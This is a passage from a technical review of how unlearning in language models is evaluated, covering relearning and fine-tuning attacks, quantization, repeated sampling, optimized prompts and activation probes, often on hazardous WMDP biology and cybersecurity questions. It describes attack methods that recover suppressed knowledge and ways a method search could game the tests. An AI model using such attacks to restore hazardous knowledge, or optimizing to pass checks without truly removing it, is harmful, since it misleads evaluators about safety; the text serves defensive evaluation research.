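An attacker would try several ways of retraining, so the test should too. With $\theta$ for the original weights and $U$ for an unlearning method, Deeb and Roger define the best method as

$$U^* = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{U}\ \max_{\text{attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{T,V}\Big[\mathrm{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

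The best unlearning method leaves the lowest accuracy on $V$ after the most effective attack that uses $T$, averaged over random splits. In the experiments, the attack is fine-tuning on $T$ at six learning rates for up to six epochs, and the reported result is the highest accuracy on $V$ across these runs.

### Why the facts must be independent

Deeb and Roger give the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. General knowledge makes both years plausible, so a model can answer such questions reliably only if something in its weights depends on the true answer. If $Y$ is the answer, treated as a random quantity, the method removes the fact completely when

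$$I(U(\theta),\,Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the answer. If the founding year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would be the same, apart from the randomness of training.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, but accuracy on $V$ is evidence about it as long as $T$ contains no information about $V$, because then the model can't have learned the held-out answers from the retraining.

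Ordinary question sets often break this condition. For example, WMDP contains two almost identically worded questions about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one were in $T$ and the other in $V$, fine-tuning would teach the model the held-out answer, and the test would indicate hidden knowledge in a model that had none. Deeb and Roger therefore removed near-duplicates from WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, along with questions that test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code does. This left only 785 of the 3,260 questions. The same condition restricts the test to facts, because a skill such as writing code is hard to divide into two parts that don't help each other.

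### Four datasets and three methods

The reduced WMDP was one of four datasets. Another, Years, contains questions about when major events of the twentieth century happened. A third was MMLU, whose subjects Deeb and Roger grouped into ten categories with little overlap, using five of them as the retain set. The fourth, Random Birthdays, pairs random names with random birth years. No model could have learned these pairs in pretraining, the long first phase of training on a huge amount of text, so Deeb and Roger taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

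Each dataset has five parts of 157 questions. Four parts, or 628 questions, served as $T$ and the fifth as $V$. Deeb and Roger ran the test with two choices of $V$, and most experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They unlearned with gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on random wrong answers, and set the strength of each so that retain accuracy fell by no more than 5%. The unlearning used plain sentences while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, so the results don't depend on a method suppressing just one format.

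Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the forget questions considerably, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. Retraining then restored most of the lost accuracy. On the three datasets that test knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

The need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain this failure. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on Years until retain accuracy was only 25%, accuracy after retraining was still high. Dropping the retain score from a search therefore wouldn't make RMU remove knowledge.

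They also checked that the test detects knowledge known to be present. They taught a model the random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide particular people's dates and couldn't just avoid the subject. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and was 82% on the retain set. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

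### The corrected birthday result

An early version of the paper reported that retraining recovered the random birthdays too. After a reviewer for the machine-learning conference ICLR asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates and reran the experiments. The recovery rate was then below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. If the original model answered nearly every birthday question correctly, a 35% recovery rate means an accuracy of about 35%, not far above guessing. The results for the other three datasets did not change.

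Two simple methods appear to have removed most of what the model learned in fine-tuning, but they only hid what it learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse.

A reader proposed a different explanation in the online discussion of the work. Random birthdays are unconnected, so the model has to memorize each one separately, which might make each easier to delete. The test might also miss birthdays the model still knows, because training on some would have no way to affect the others. Roger thought this plausible, but answered that the exact year of a historical event is also a fairly isolated fact. If isolation were the cause, recovery should rise gradually from the birthdays through Years and WMDP to MMLU. Instead, recovery was about equal on Years, WMDP and MMLU, and only the birthdays differed.

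Two other results count against the idea that the test can't detect isolated facts. Retraining recovered the birthdays both after RMU and in the experiment with fixed layers. The test could still miss facts that gradient difference had hidden one by one, each in a different way. Another reader suggested scattering invented facts through a pretraining corpus, which would help distinguish between the explanations. These facts would be as random as the birthdays, but the model would learn them during pretraining instead of fine-tuning.

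Whichever explanation is right, the result is a reason for caution about TOFU, whose invented authors also enter the model through fine-tuning. EvoMU and the agents in FML-bench both searched on TOFU. A search like theirs could find a method that removes facts about TOFU's authors but only hides facts learned in pretraining, and a retraining test on more TOFU questions wouldn't reveal the difference. Failure on TOFU is still informative, since its facts seem to be the easier kind to remove. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their evidence comes from one dataset, but they recommend testing on knowledge from pretraining. There is usually no reference model for such knowledge, so a careful tester would use both kinds of fact.

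### Looser relearning tests

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) had already used retraining as one of eight ways to examine a model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) criticize this check because the retraining text, the first three books, directly answers some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are.

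Hu and colleagues instead retrain on text related to the questions that doesn't contain the answers, a method they call benign relearning. They first used gradient ascent to make the small model Phi-1.5 forget ten TOFU authors, one of whom wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". When given the first title and asked for another, the unlearned model produced a made-up title, "Tensor Law". After retraining on questions that mention only the first book, it produced "Le Petit Sultan". Relearned models recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. The decline fits the corrected birthday result, but it may also reflect gradient ascent damaging the whole model.

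For WMDP, Hu and colleagues took 15 questions, found public articles on the same topics, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. An automated judge then scored answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.9. Unlearning with gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO lowered the average to between 1.0 and 1.7, and relearning on those paragraphs raised it to between 5.1 and 5.2. These runs used LoRA for unlearning, as EvoMU does, and they found that LoRA makes unlearning particularly easy to reverse. When unlearning changed all the weights instead, relearning still raised the score after gradient ascent from 1.3 to 6.2.

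Background reading on influenza is related to questions about influenza, so these results show what an attacker can get from a model more clearly than they show what its weights contain. Hu and colleagues tested how the strength of such a connection matters in a controlled experiment. They trained a model on lists of names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair, made it forget the lists, and retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". The retrained model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test when the pair had appeared seven times per list, in 23% of tests when it had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once. Knowledge with weak links to the retraining text can therefore stay hidden, although the original model may not have linked the names strongly either when the pair appeared only once per list.

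In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared retraining with other attacks on a larger scale. They used eight methods to make the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 forget WMDP's biology, then applied five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights. Fine-tuning was the most effective attack, and 16 steps were enough to undo the unlearning. The table shows percentage accuracy on the biology questions for some of the methods. The unlearning score combines the fall in that accuracy with the loss of general ability, and 1 is ideal.

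| Method | Unlearning score | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| Tampering attack resistance | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 |

A search that ranked methods by the unlearning score would have chosen representation rerouting, and tests with prompt attacks would have supported that choice. But tampering raised the unlearned model's accuracy to within five points of the original's. The only method that withstood the attacks reasonably well trains the model to resist fine-tuning, and it left the model barely able to write. Some of the fine-tuning used WMDP's own forget or retain text, so part of the recovery could be new learning,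 though a model can learn little in 16 steps.

Results from 2026 suggest that the choice of retraining data strongly affects how much knowledge returns. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which studies methods that redirect activations as RMU does, a small number of samples related to the forget set fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated samples did not. Attacks aimed at biology also restored some knowledge of cybersecurity, which biology texts are unlikely to have taught. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies sentence structure as a cause of recovery that is easy to miss. A tester who retrains on text with only one kind of sentence structure may therefore underestimate how much knowledge remains.

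A few newer methods resist retraining better. *Unlearning That Lasts* proposes JensUn, which trains the model to answer "No idea" to forget-set questions. Its loss measures the distance between probability distributions and, unlike the loss in gradient ascent, has a lower limit. The paper reports that little of the forgotten knowledge came back after fine-tuning on other topics, on the retain set, or on part of the forget set, even though the model had learned the facts in pretraining. This is a counterexample to any claim that such knowledge always returns. But, as with EvoMU's model, resistance to retraining doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger tried many learning rates and training lengths and recovered knowledge from a model designed to resist fine-tuning, so a claim of near-irreversible forgetting needs a test at least as thorough.

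*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's test to a new method and accounts for differences in accuracy before retraining. Papers often report how far accuracy rises during retraining. If one model goes from 30% to 60% and another from 45% to 60%, the first has the larger rise, but both end up with the same amount of usable knowledge. The paper therefore saves a copy of each model after every epoch of unlearning and compares copies with nearly equal forget accuracy and similar general ability. Even then, its method leaves lower accuracy on the held-out questions after retraining.

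### The inhibitor hypothesis

Training on some forgotten facts can bring back unrelated ones. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that this happens because unlearning adds a single "inhibitor", a mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set in the right context but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. In their account, retraining on any part of the forget set switches off the inhibitor, so all the facts return together.

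They tested the idea by trying to build several inhibitors instead of one. Their method, layered unlearning, divides the forget set into parts, say A, B and C. It first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. Because the model still has to answer questions about B and C during the first stage, that stage should create an inhibitor that covers only A. If the hypothesis is right, retraining on B will switch off the inhibitors that cover B, but A will stay suppressed.

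In a one-layer language model with a vocabulary of three tokens, ordinary unlearning reduced accuracy on task A from 0.91 to 0.33, and retraining on task B raised it to 0.76. After layered unlearning, the same retraining raised accuracy on task A only to 0.51. The table shows Zephyr-7B's percentage accuracy on a part of WMDP that was left out of retraining. The model was retrained on either multiple-choice questions or raw text covering the same material.

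| Retrained on → tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| C → A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| A → B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| A → C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |

The barrier works in only one direction, as the hypothesis predicts. Retraining on later parts brings back little of A, while retraining on A brings back B and C about as easily as before.

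The 26% in the second row also shows how the retraining test can give the wrong result. A tester who retrained on C with multiple-choice questions would see the model only guessing about A and conclude that A is gone, but retraining on raw text about C raises accuracy on A to 36%. A search that included the multiple-choice test in its score could find something like layered unlearning on its own, since separate inhibitors are one way to pass that test. Qian and colleagues retrained on every combination of parts to avoid such gaps, but $k$ parts have $2^k - 2$ combinations, which is 6 for three parts and 1,022 for ten.

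These results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. Nobody has located an inhibitor in Zephyr-7B. In the small language model, Qian and colleagues transferred most of the resistance by copying its attention components, the parts that let it use earlier tokens. Their demonstration with a simple classifier of points on a plane is weaker evidence. Retraining on B restored 93% of the performance on A, and recovery was stronger where the regions for A and B overlapped more. But when the regions overlap, training on B would teach even a new classifier something about A.

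### Whether an emptied region could refill

A reader of Deeb and Roger's work imagined removing everything about Harry Potter, and nothing else, from a model. This might leave a gap where that knowledge had been, and a little training on related text might be enough to restore all of it. The test would then wrongly indicate that the knowledge had only been hidden. Roger replied that such a model would not be very reassuring, because someone misusing it could exploit the gap too.

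Independent facts allow a better reply. A model can fill a gap with the right answer only if something narrows down what the answer is. If the model answers correctly and neither the retraining data nor general knowledge narrows it down, the shape of the gap must depend on the answer. The weights then still contain the information, so under the definition above it hasn't been removed. In the Porto example, a model could not work out from the gap left by a true deletion that the missing city was Porto and not Lyon.

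The objection does hold for tests on connected knowledge, because a model that has lost one step of a procedure might reconstruct it from the steps before and after. Fast reconstruction is as bad as stored knowledge for someone worried about misuse, but it isn't evidence that the unlearning method failed to delete the step.

### Whether the test teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that retraining can teach a model the knowledge that the test then detects. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the 2,000 questions. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it had never seen any of the authors, but its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly. They attribute the rise to spurious correlations in TOFU, patterns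 that let a model do better on one author's questions after training on another's.

This is a serious problem for any retraining test that compares a model's accuracy with the 25% expected from guessing. Deeb and Roger addressed it for the birthdays by giving the same retraining to a model that had never learned them, which reached at most 31.2% accuracy. They couldn't run this control for Years, MMLU or WMDP, because they had no version of Llama 3 without that knowledge. One substitute would be to write questions in the same style about events after the model's training data ends, retrain on some, and measure how much accuracy on the others rises. Because the model couldn't have learned about those events earlier, any rise would come from the question style.

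The size of the recovery also matters. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 29.9%, and retraining on five samples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. The original model scored 64.4%. A model can't learn the answers to more than a thousand questions from five samples, and Feng and colleagues agree that the unlearning was weak in this case. They propose that testers disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may put into the model.

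They also found that the result depends on whether the model's answer is taken to be the letter it rates most likely or the option whose full text it rates most likely. After retraining, unlearned models largely regained the original accuracy on WMDP's biology questions when scored by letter but not when scored by full text, and the difference was greatest for NPO. Hu and colleagues similarly found that models unlearned with RMU easily relearned to pick the right option but not to complete sentences. Either scoring by letter overstates how much knowledge has returned or scoring by full text understates it, so a tester should report both scores.

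### Relearning speed and the reference model

Some tests retrain on the forget set itself and measure how much knowledge comes back, or how quickly. In *BLADE* (2026), one epoch of training on TOFU's forget set worsened the results of both methods tested. As with EvoMU's relearning check, this damage alone is weak evidence about what the weights contained, because the retraining also teaches the answers. Deeb and Roger similarly criticize relearning time because it has no natural baseline for judging whether 50 steps is fast or slow.

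The remedy is to retrain the reference model in the same way. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), which modifies how unlearning methods update the weights, retrains each unlearned model on a random tenth of the forget set and plots the rise in extraction strength. The same plot includes a model trained only on the retain data, whose curve stays low throughout. NPO with the modified updates stays close to that curve. This is much stronger evidence than a low curve alone, although the random tenth may overlap with the test material.

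If unlearning has badly damaged a model, this test can wrongly suggest either that the knowledge was removed or that it was only hidden. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports three unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 that had collapsed. Retraining failed to repair them, so their forget accuracy rose by at most 1.2 percentage points, which could be mistaken for excellent removal. Forget accuracy rose in a version of Zephyr wrecked by gradient ascent, which *TRIAGE* attributes to a partial repair of the model and not to the return of the forgotten knowledge. Testers should therefore check that a model still works before they retrain it, and measure its accuracy on unrelated questions before and after retraining.

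### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a retrained model is guessing, at 25%, or has an accuracy of 35%. A model that knows a fraction $k$ of the held-out facts and guesses the rest scores $0.25 + 0.75k$, so 35% corresponds to knowing about 13% of them. The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The usual approximation for a one-sided test gives

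$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} + 0.842\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.65}}{0.35 - 0.25}\right)^2 \approx 124$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points below which 95% and 80% of a standard normal distribution lie. The 124 questions are all in the held-out part, and the retraining needs separate questions. Detecting smaller remnants takes far more held-out questions. The tester would need about 480 to detect an accuracy of 30%, which corresponds to about 7% of the facts remaining.

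Deeb and Roger's held-out parts of 157 questions are thus large enough to detect an accuracy of 35%. With that many questions, any accuracy above 30.7% is significantly better than guessing. But the model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2%, so a comparison with guessing would have wrongly indicated that it had hidden knowledge of the birthdays.

Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained reference model avoids this mistake. Both accuracies are now uncertain, so it takes about 260 questions to tell 25% from 35% if one treats the two models' results as independent samples. Giving both models the same questions can reduce that number.

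Part of the 31.2% may be luck, since it is the best result over several learning rates and epochs. If a tester tries 36 independent settings, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84%. The real chance is lower because the settings aren't independent (they all use the same questions, and many come from successive epochs of one run), but it is still well above 5%. The tester can avoid this problem by choosing the learning rate and number of epochs on one held-out part and measuring accuracy on another.

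## Testing without retraining: prompts, repeated sampling, internal readings and compression

A thorough retraining test needs many training runs and hundreds of independent facts. Several other tests look for the forgotten answers while leaving the model's weights unchanged or only rounding them. The tests that need the fewest resources reuse questions the tester already has.

In nearly all of these tests, a positive result means that the model again gives answers it was meant to forget. This is evidence of suppression only if the test didn't supply the answers and a reference model wouldn't have produced them as often. A negative result is weaker evidence, since it shows only that one method found nothing.

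### Compression

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, usually so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A 4-bit weight, for example, can take at most 16 values. Dorna and colleagues used quantization to test forget scores. The tester quantizes the unlearned model and repeats the same questions. Because rounding the weights adds no knowledge, any answers that return were still stored in the unlearned model.

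*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) drew attention to this effect with an example in which compression restored knowledge retention to about 89%. Its explanation is that unlearning barely changes the weights, so compression rounds the weights of the original and unlearned models to nearly the same values. For example, if the allowed values are 0.02 apart and unlearning lowers a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0309, both numbers round to 0.04 and the change is lost.

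This explanation is incomplete. Yuan and Yuan (2026) point out in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* that small changes normally survive rounding if they are spread over many weights. In the example, a shift of 0.0003 moves about 1.5% of weights across a rounding boundary. Rounding then changes each of those weights by the full step of 0.02, so the average change across all weights is still 0.0003.

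They trace much of the problem to the unlearning software. It often stores weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number. At a common learning rate, one training step changes a weight by roughly 0.00001. For weights above about 0.004, this is less than half the gap, so the new value rounds back to the old one. In widely used programs for MUSE and TOFU, between 83% and 95% of the weights never changed. The changes accumulated in weights near zero, where some 4-bit formats erase them.

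Yuan and Yuan then changed only the rounding used during unlearning. Stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average rounded value equals the original. On the MUSE news articles, stochastic rounding cut the verbatim memory score after 4-bit compression from 30.2 to 0.09. Both models had overshot badly before compression, scoring 0 against the reference model's 20.0. In runs that stopped earlier, scores were around 10 before compression, which then added 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and 2.1 with stochastic rounding.

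The same loss function can therefore pass or fail the compression test depending on numerical details such as the learning rate, which a search could learn to tune. In a single run, doubling the learning rate left a score of only 0.9 after compression. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gets similar protection from LoRA, which concentrates the change in its add-on matrices. But Hu and colleagues found that LoRA also makes unlearning easier to reverse, so a search that rewarded surviving compression might favour methods that do worse on the retraining test. EvoMU trains every candidate with LoRA, so its winners might pass the compression test only because of LoRA.

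A broken model can also pass the compression test. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that compression raised one of SimNPO's forget scores on MUSE from 0 to 71.3, compared with 14.0 for the compressed reference model. Gradient ascent stayed at 0 on every forget score, as expected from a method that destroys the model.

### Repeated sampling

Benchmarks usually score one answer per question, which the model generates by choosing the most likely token at each step. Users of a deployed chatbot normally get a random sample instead, and can ask again. If unlearning has only lowered the probability of the right answer to 2%, the single-answer test will miss it.

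Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure how much the most revealing of $k$ sampled answers gives away. When each answer either reveals the fact or doesn't, the measure is the chance that at least one of the $k$ reveals it. The tester draws a larger number of samples, $n$, counts the $c$ that reveal the fact, and computes

$$\mathrm{leak@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

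If 4 of 200 samples reveal the fact, leak@1 is 2% and leak@50 is 69%.

The next table gives results on TOFU for a model with 1 billion weights. A separate language model checked whether each answer implied the correct one. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are newer unlearning methods, and RULE is the paper's own method.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
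| Reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The reference model, which never read about these authors, still answers 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting is therefore too strong. In their MUSE experiment, for example, one question asks which number will replace 666 on a Polish bus route to Hel. The reference model had never seen the article, but its 64 answers included the correct one, 669.

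The useful measure is how much more a model leaks than the reference model. NPO covers 69% of the distance from the original model to the reference model with one sample but only 53% with 128, so repeated sampling reveals some knowledge that a single sample misses. It can also change the ranking of methods. LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO with one sample but more with 128.

Sampling settings also affect how much leakage a test finds. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability called top-p. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with more samples, even at a high temperature, which makes choices more random. A tester who keeps a restrictive default may therefore find no leakage.

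Even with the right settings, a negative result only puts an upper limit on how often the model would give the answer. If none of 200 samples reveals a fact, the model could still reveal it about 1.5% of the time. The test also does not distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that is damaged. On WMDP's biology questions, the NPO model's score stayed at 26% however many samples the tester drew. That model wrote gibberish when it had to answer freely, and it chose "Sorry, I don't know the answer" more than 90% of the time when the researchers added that option.

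RULE shows how a search could learn to pass a repeated-sampling test. After each round of unlearning, RULE samples answers from the model, adds the revealing ones to the forget set, and trains again. Its leak@128 is 0.041, about a fifteenth of the reference model's. A search that minimizes leak@k would reward this overshoot, even though the model now leaks far less than the reference.

### Reworded and reversed questions

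The next test takes more work because it requires writing new questions about the same facts. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) took facts from public databases and used a language model to write several kinds of question about each. Some paraphrase the direct question, some reverse it (for example, by naming a capital and asking for the country), and some take two or three steps to answer. They used only the direct questions for unlearning.

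The forgetting score is one minus ROUGE-L, so a higher score means less knowledge. With NPO on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the score was 0.635 on direct questions and 0.595 on paraphrases, but only 0.406 on multi-step questions and 0.209 on reversed ones. The reversed questions had scored 0.096 before unlearning, so most of that knowledge was still available. Interpreting these scores requires the baseline from before unlearning. On Mistral-7B, the multi-step questions already scored 0.582 before any unlearning, so only part of NPO's final score of 0.998 reflects forgetting caused by the method.

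If a model answers a reversed question that gives no clue to the answer, its forgetting was tied to particular wording. A model that fails to answer may have learned to avoid the topic in several forms of question. A search can easily pass this test once it has access to the question types, because it can add them to the forget set.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, choose the rewording by measuring what the model responds to. They remove each token $x_i$ from a prompt $x$ in turn and record the change in the average log-probability of the answer $y$:

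$$C(x_i, y) = \mathrm{LP}(x, y) - \mathrm{LP}(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y)$$

A large positive value means the token supports the answer. Where unlearning had worked, the tokens that used to support the right answer had often lost their influence. The researchers then asked the question again with added emphasis on those tokens. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this recovered 51% of the forgotten answers on news articles, 31% on the Harry Potter books and 54% on WMDP's biology questions. Random sampling recovered 34%, 15% and 31%, respectively.

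Lucky guesses probably account for part of the WMDP figure. The test tries several sets of tokens for each question, and a model that guessed independently on four versions of a four-option question would be right at least once 68% of the time. The news and book questions have no options to guess from, so recovered answers to them are better evidence, though the comparison still lacks a reference model.

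Zhang, Qian and colleagues also saved five copies of each model during unlearning and measured how often each copy gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers. No method came close to achieving both low recovery and low damage. With NPO plus a term to protect other knowledge, the targeted knowledge was mostly recoverable at first, but the method became mostly destructive as training continued. A falling recovery rate can therefore simply mean that the model has stopped answering properly.

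### Optimized prompts and harmless neighbours

A more demanding test uses a program to search for prompts that bring answers back. Some programs need the model's weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would help, while others only exchange messages with it. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) applied three such programs to unlearned models and recorded the highest accuracy any of them reached on WMDP.

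They added 100 harmless questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, on topics close to the hazardous ones, to detect damage that a broad exam such as MMLU would miss. The table gives percentage accuracy in biology for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. ELM ("erasure of language memory") and OrthoGrad are other unlearning methods.

| Method | Hazardous questions | With strongest prompts | MMLU | Harmless neighbours |
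|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |

RMU and SimNPO are about one point apart on the ordinary test but 32 points apart under the strongest prompts. A search that used only the ordinary test would rate them about equally. SimNPO's recovery to 60% is strong evidence of suppression, since that is close to the original model's accuracy.

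RMU can pass the strongest prompt test available while the knowledge is still in the weights. Diamant and colleagues describe its result as robust erasure, but Deeb and Roger's retraining test recovered knowledge that RMU had hidden. RMU also lowered the model's MMLU accuracy by 20 points and left it guessing on harmless biology questions. A model that can no longer answer biology questions will pass any prompt test about biology.

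The harmless questions also reveal damage where MMLU scores barely change. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by about one point on MMLU and three on MMLU's biology subjects, but by 51 points on the harmless neighbouring questions. The size of this gap is uncertain because GPT-5.2 wrote the neighbouring questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. The original models' near-perfect scores also suggest that these questions are easier than WMDP's.

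Low scores on harmless questions don't always mean that the harmless knowledge is gone, either. ELM reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the neighbouring biology questions to 28%. When the researchers put other harmless questions and their answers before each one, accuracy rose to 93%. With examples from MMLU's biology subjects, accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 27% to 56%. For most other methods, such examples pushed accuracy towards 25%, and several models had exactly the same score. This would happen if the models gave the same letter to every question.

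A prompt test is valid only if the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Diamant and colleagues dropped a fourth program because its prompts gave hints, such as mentioning changes in a bacterium's surface proteins before asking how the bacterium evades vaccines. A good control is to give the same prompts to a model that lacks the knowledge. If the program uses correct answers to tune its prompts, the tester should also measure accuracy on questions the program didn't use for tuning.

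### Facts that give the answer away

A model may lose a fact but keep others from which someone could work it out. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still has the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

They chose 200 facts that the original model knew and unlearned them. For each, they asked the unlearned model about related facts, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and kept those it confirmed with enough confidence. Chains of up to three facts could connect the subject to the answer. A stronger language model then saw only the confirmed facts and rated from 0 to 5 how firmly they implied the forgotten one. With $f$ for this rating, the effectiveness of unlearning is

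$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_{\text{before}} - f_{\text{after}}}{f_{\text{before}}}\right]$$

A fact whose rating falls from 5 to 4 contributes 0.2.

In most experiments, effectiveness was at least 20% lower by this measure than when the judge saw only the model's answer about the forgotten fact. In one case, a model became unsure whether the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and that company to the building, and the judge inferred the forgotten fact from those links.

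Some of the percentages exaggerate the effect because the starting values are tiny. A fall from 0.026 to −0.052 counts as a 300% reduction, although the unlearning had done almost nothing. Where unlearning was strong, the difference was often small. One method fell only from 0.963 to 0.941, but it also changed the model's answers to about 39% of nearby questions that it should have left alone.

Wei and colleagues checked the judge on 50 facts, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. The judge sometimes missed chains of several steps, while the students overlooked connections in sets of 50 to 100 facts.

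A positive result doesn't show that the forgotten fact is still in the weights, because a reference model that knew the related facts but had never seen the target would also fail. A positive result is still a failure when the aim is to prevent misuse, but perhaps not for a privacy request if the remaining facts come from data the company may keep. A negative result depends on the database that supplied the candidate facts, because the tester can't ask about a connection that isn't in it. A search could pass the test by damaging everything near the target, so the test needs a strict retain score for neighbouring facts.

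### Reading the activations

A tester can examine the network's activations instead of asking it questions. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict something from the activations at one layer. Training the probe doesn't change the network's own weights.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, used probes on image classifiers that had unlearned whole classes. They trained a new final layer on labelled examples of every class, including the forgotten one. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class. "Random labels" is a method that trains the model on wrong labels for that class, and CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

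| Model | CIFAR-10, ordinary test | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Reference | 0.0 | 77.4 | 85.2 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 79.0 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 67.2 |

After training on random labels, the CIFAR-10 classifier never identified the forgotten class, but the probe did so almost as well as the original model. The reference model had never seen the class, but its probe still reached 77.4%, because features learned from other pictures help with recognizing new ones. Only the 15 points above that score are evidence of hidden knowledge. On CIFAR-100, the reference model's probe scored higher than those of the original and all the unlearned models, so the test couldn't detect hidden knowledge of that class.

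In a second, more conclusive experiment, Gao, Unal and colleagues applied the same unlearning methods to the final layer alone. Most of these models also scored zero or nearly zero on the forgotten classes and kept their accuracy on the others, although every layer below was identical to the original. A model can therefore get good forget and retain scores even when almost the whole network is unchanged.

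It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, and the researchers leave that to future work. A probe can learn to recognize a class of pictures from generally useful features, but it can't recover an arbitrary fact, such as an invented author's birthplace, from a model that never learned it. This could make probing more informative for language models, provided that the tester doesn't train the probe on the forgotten facts. The tester could instead train it to separate true from false statements about other subjects, then apply it to statements about the forgotten ones. If it did better than the same kind of probe on a reference model, the information would have to come from the unlearned model.

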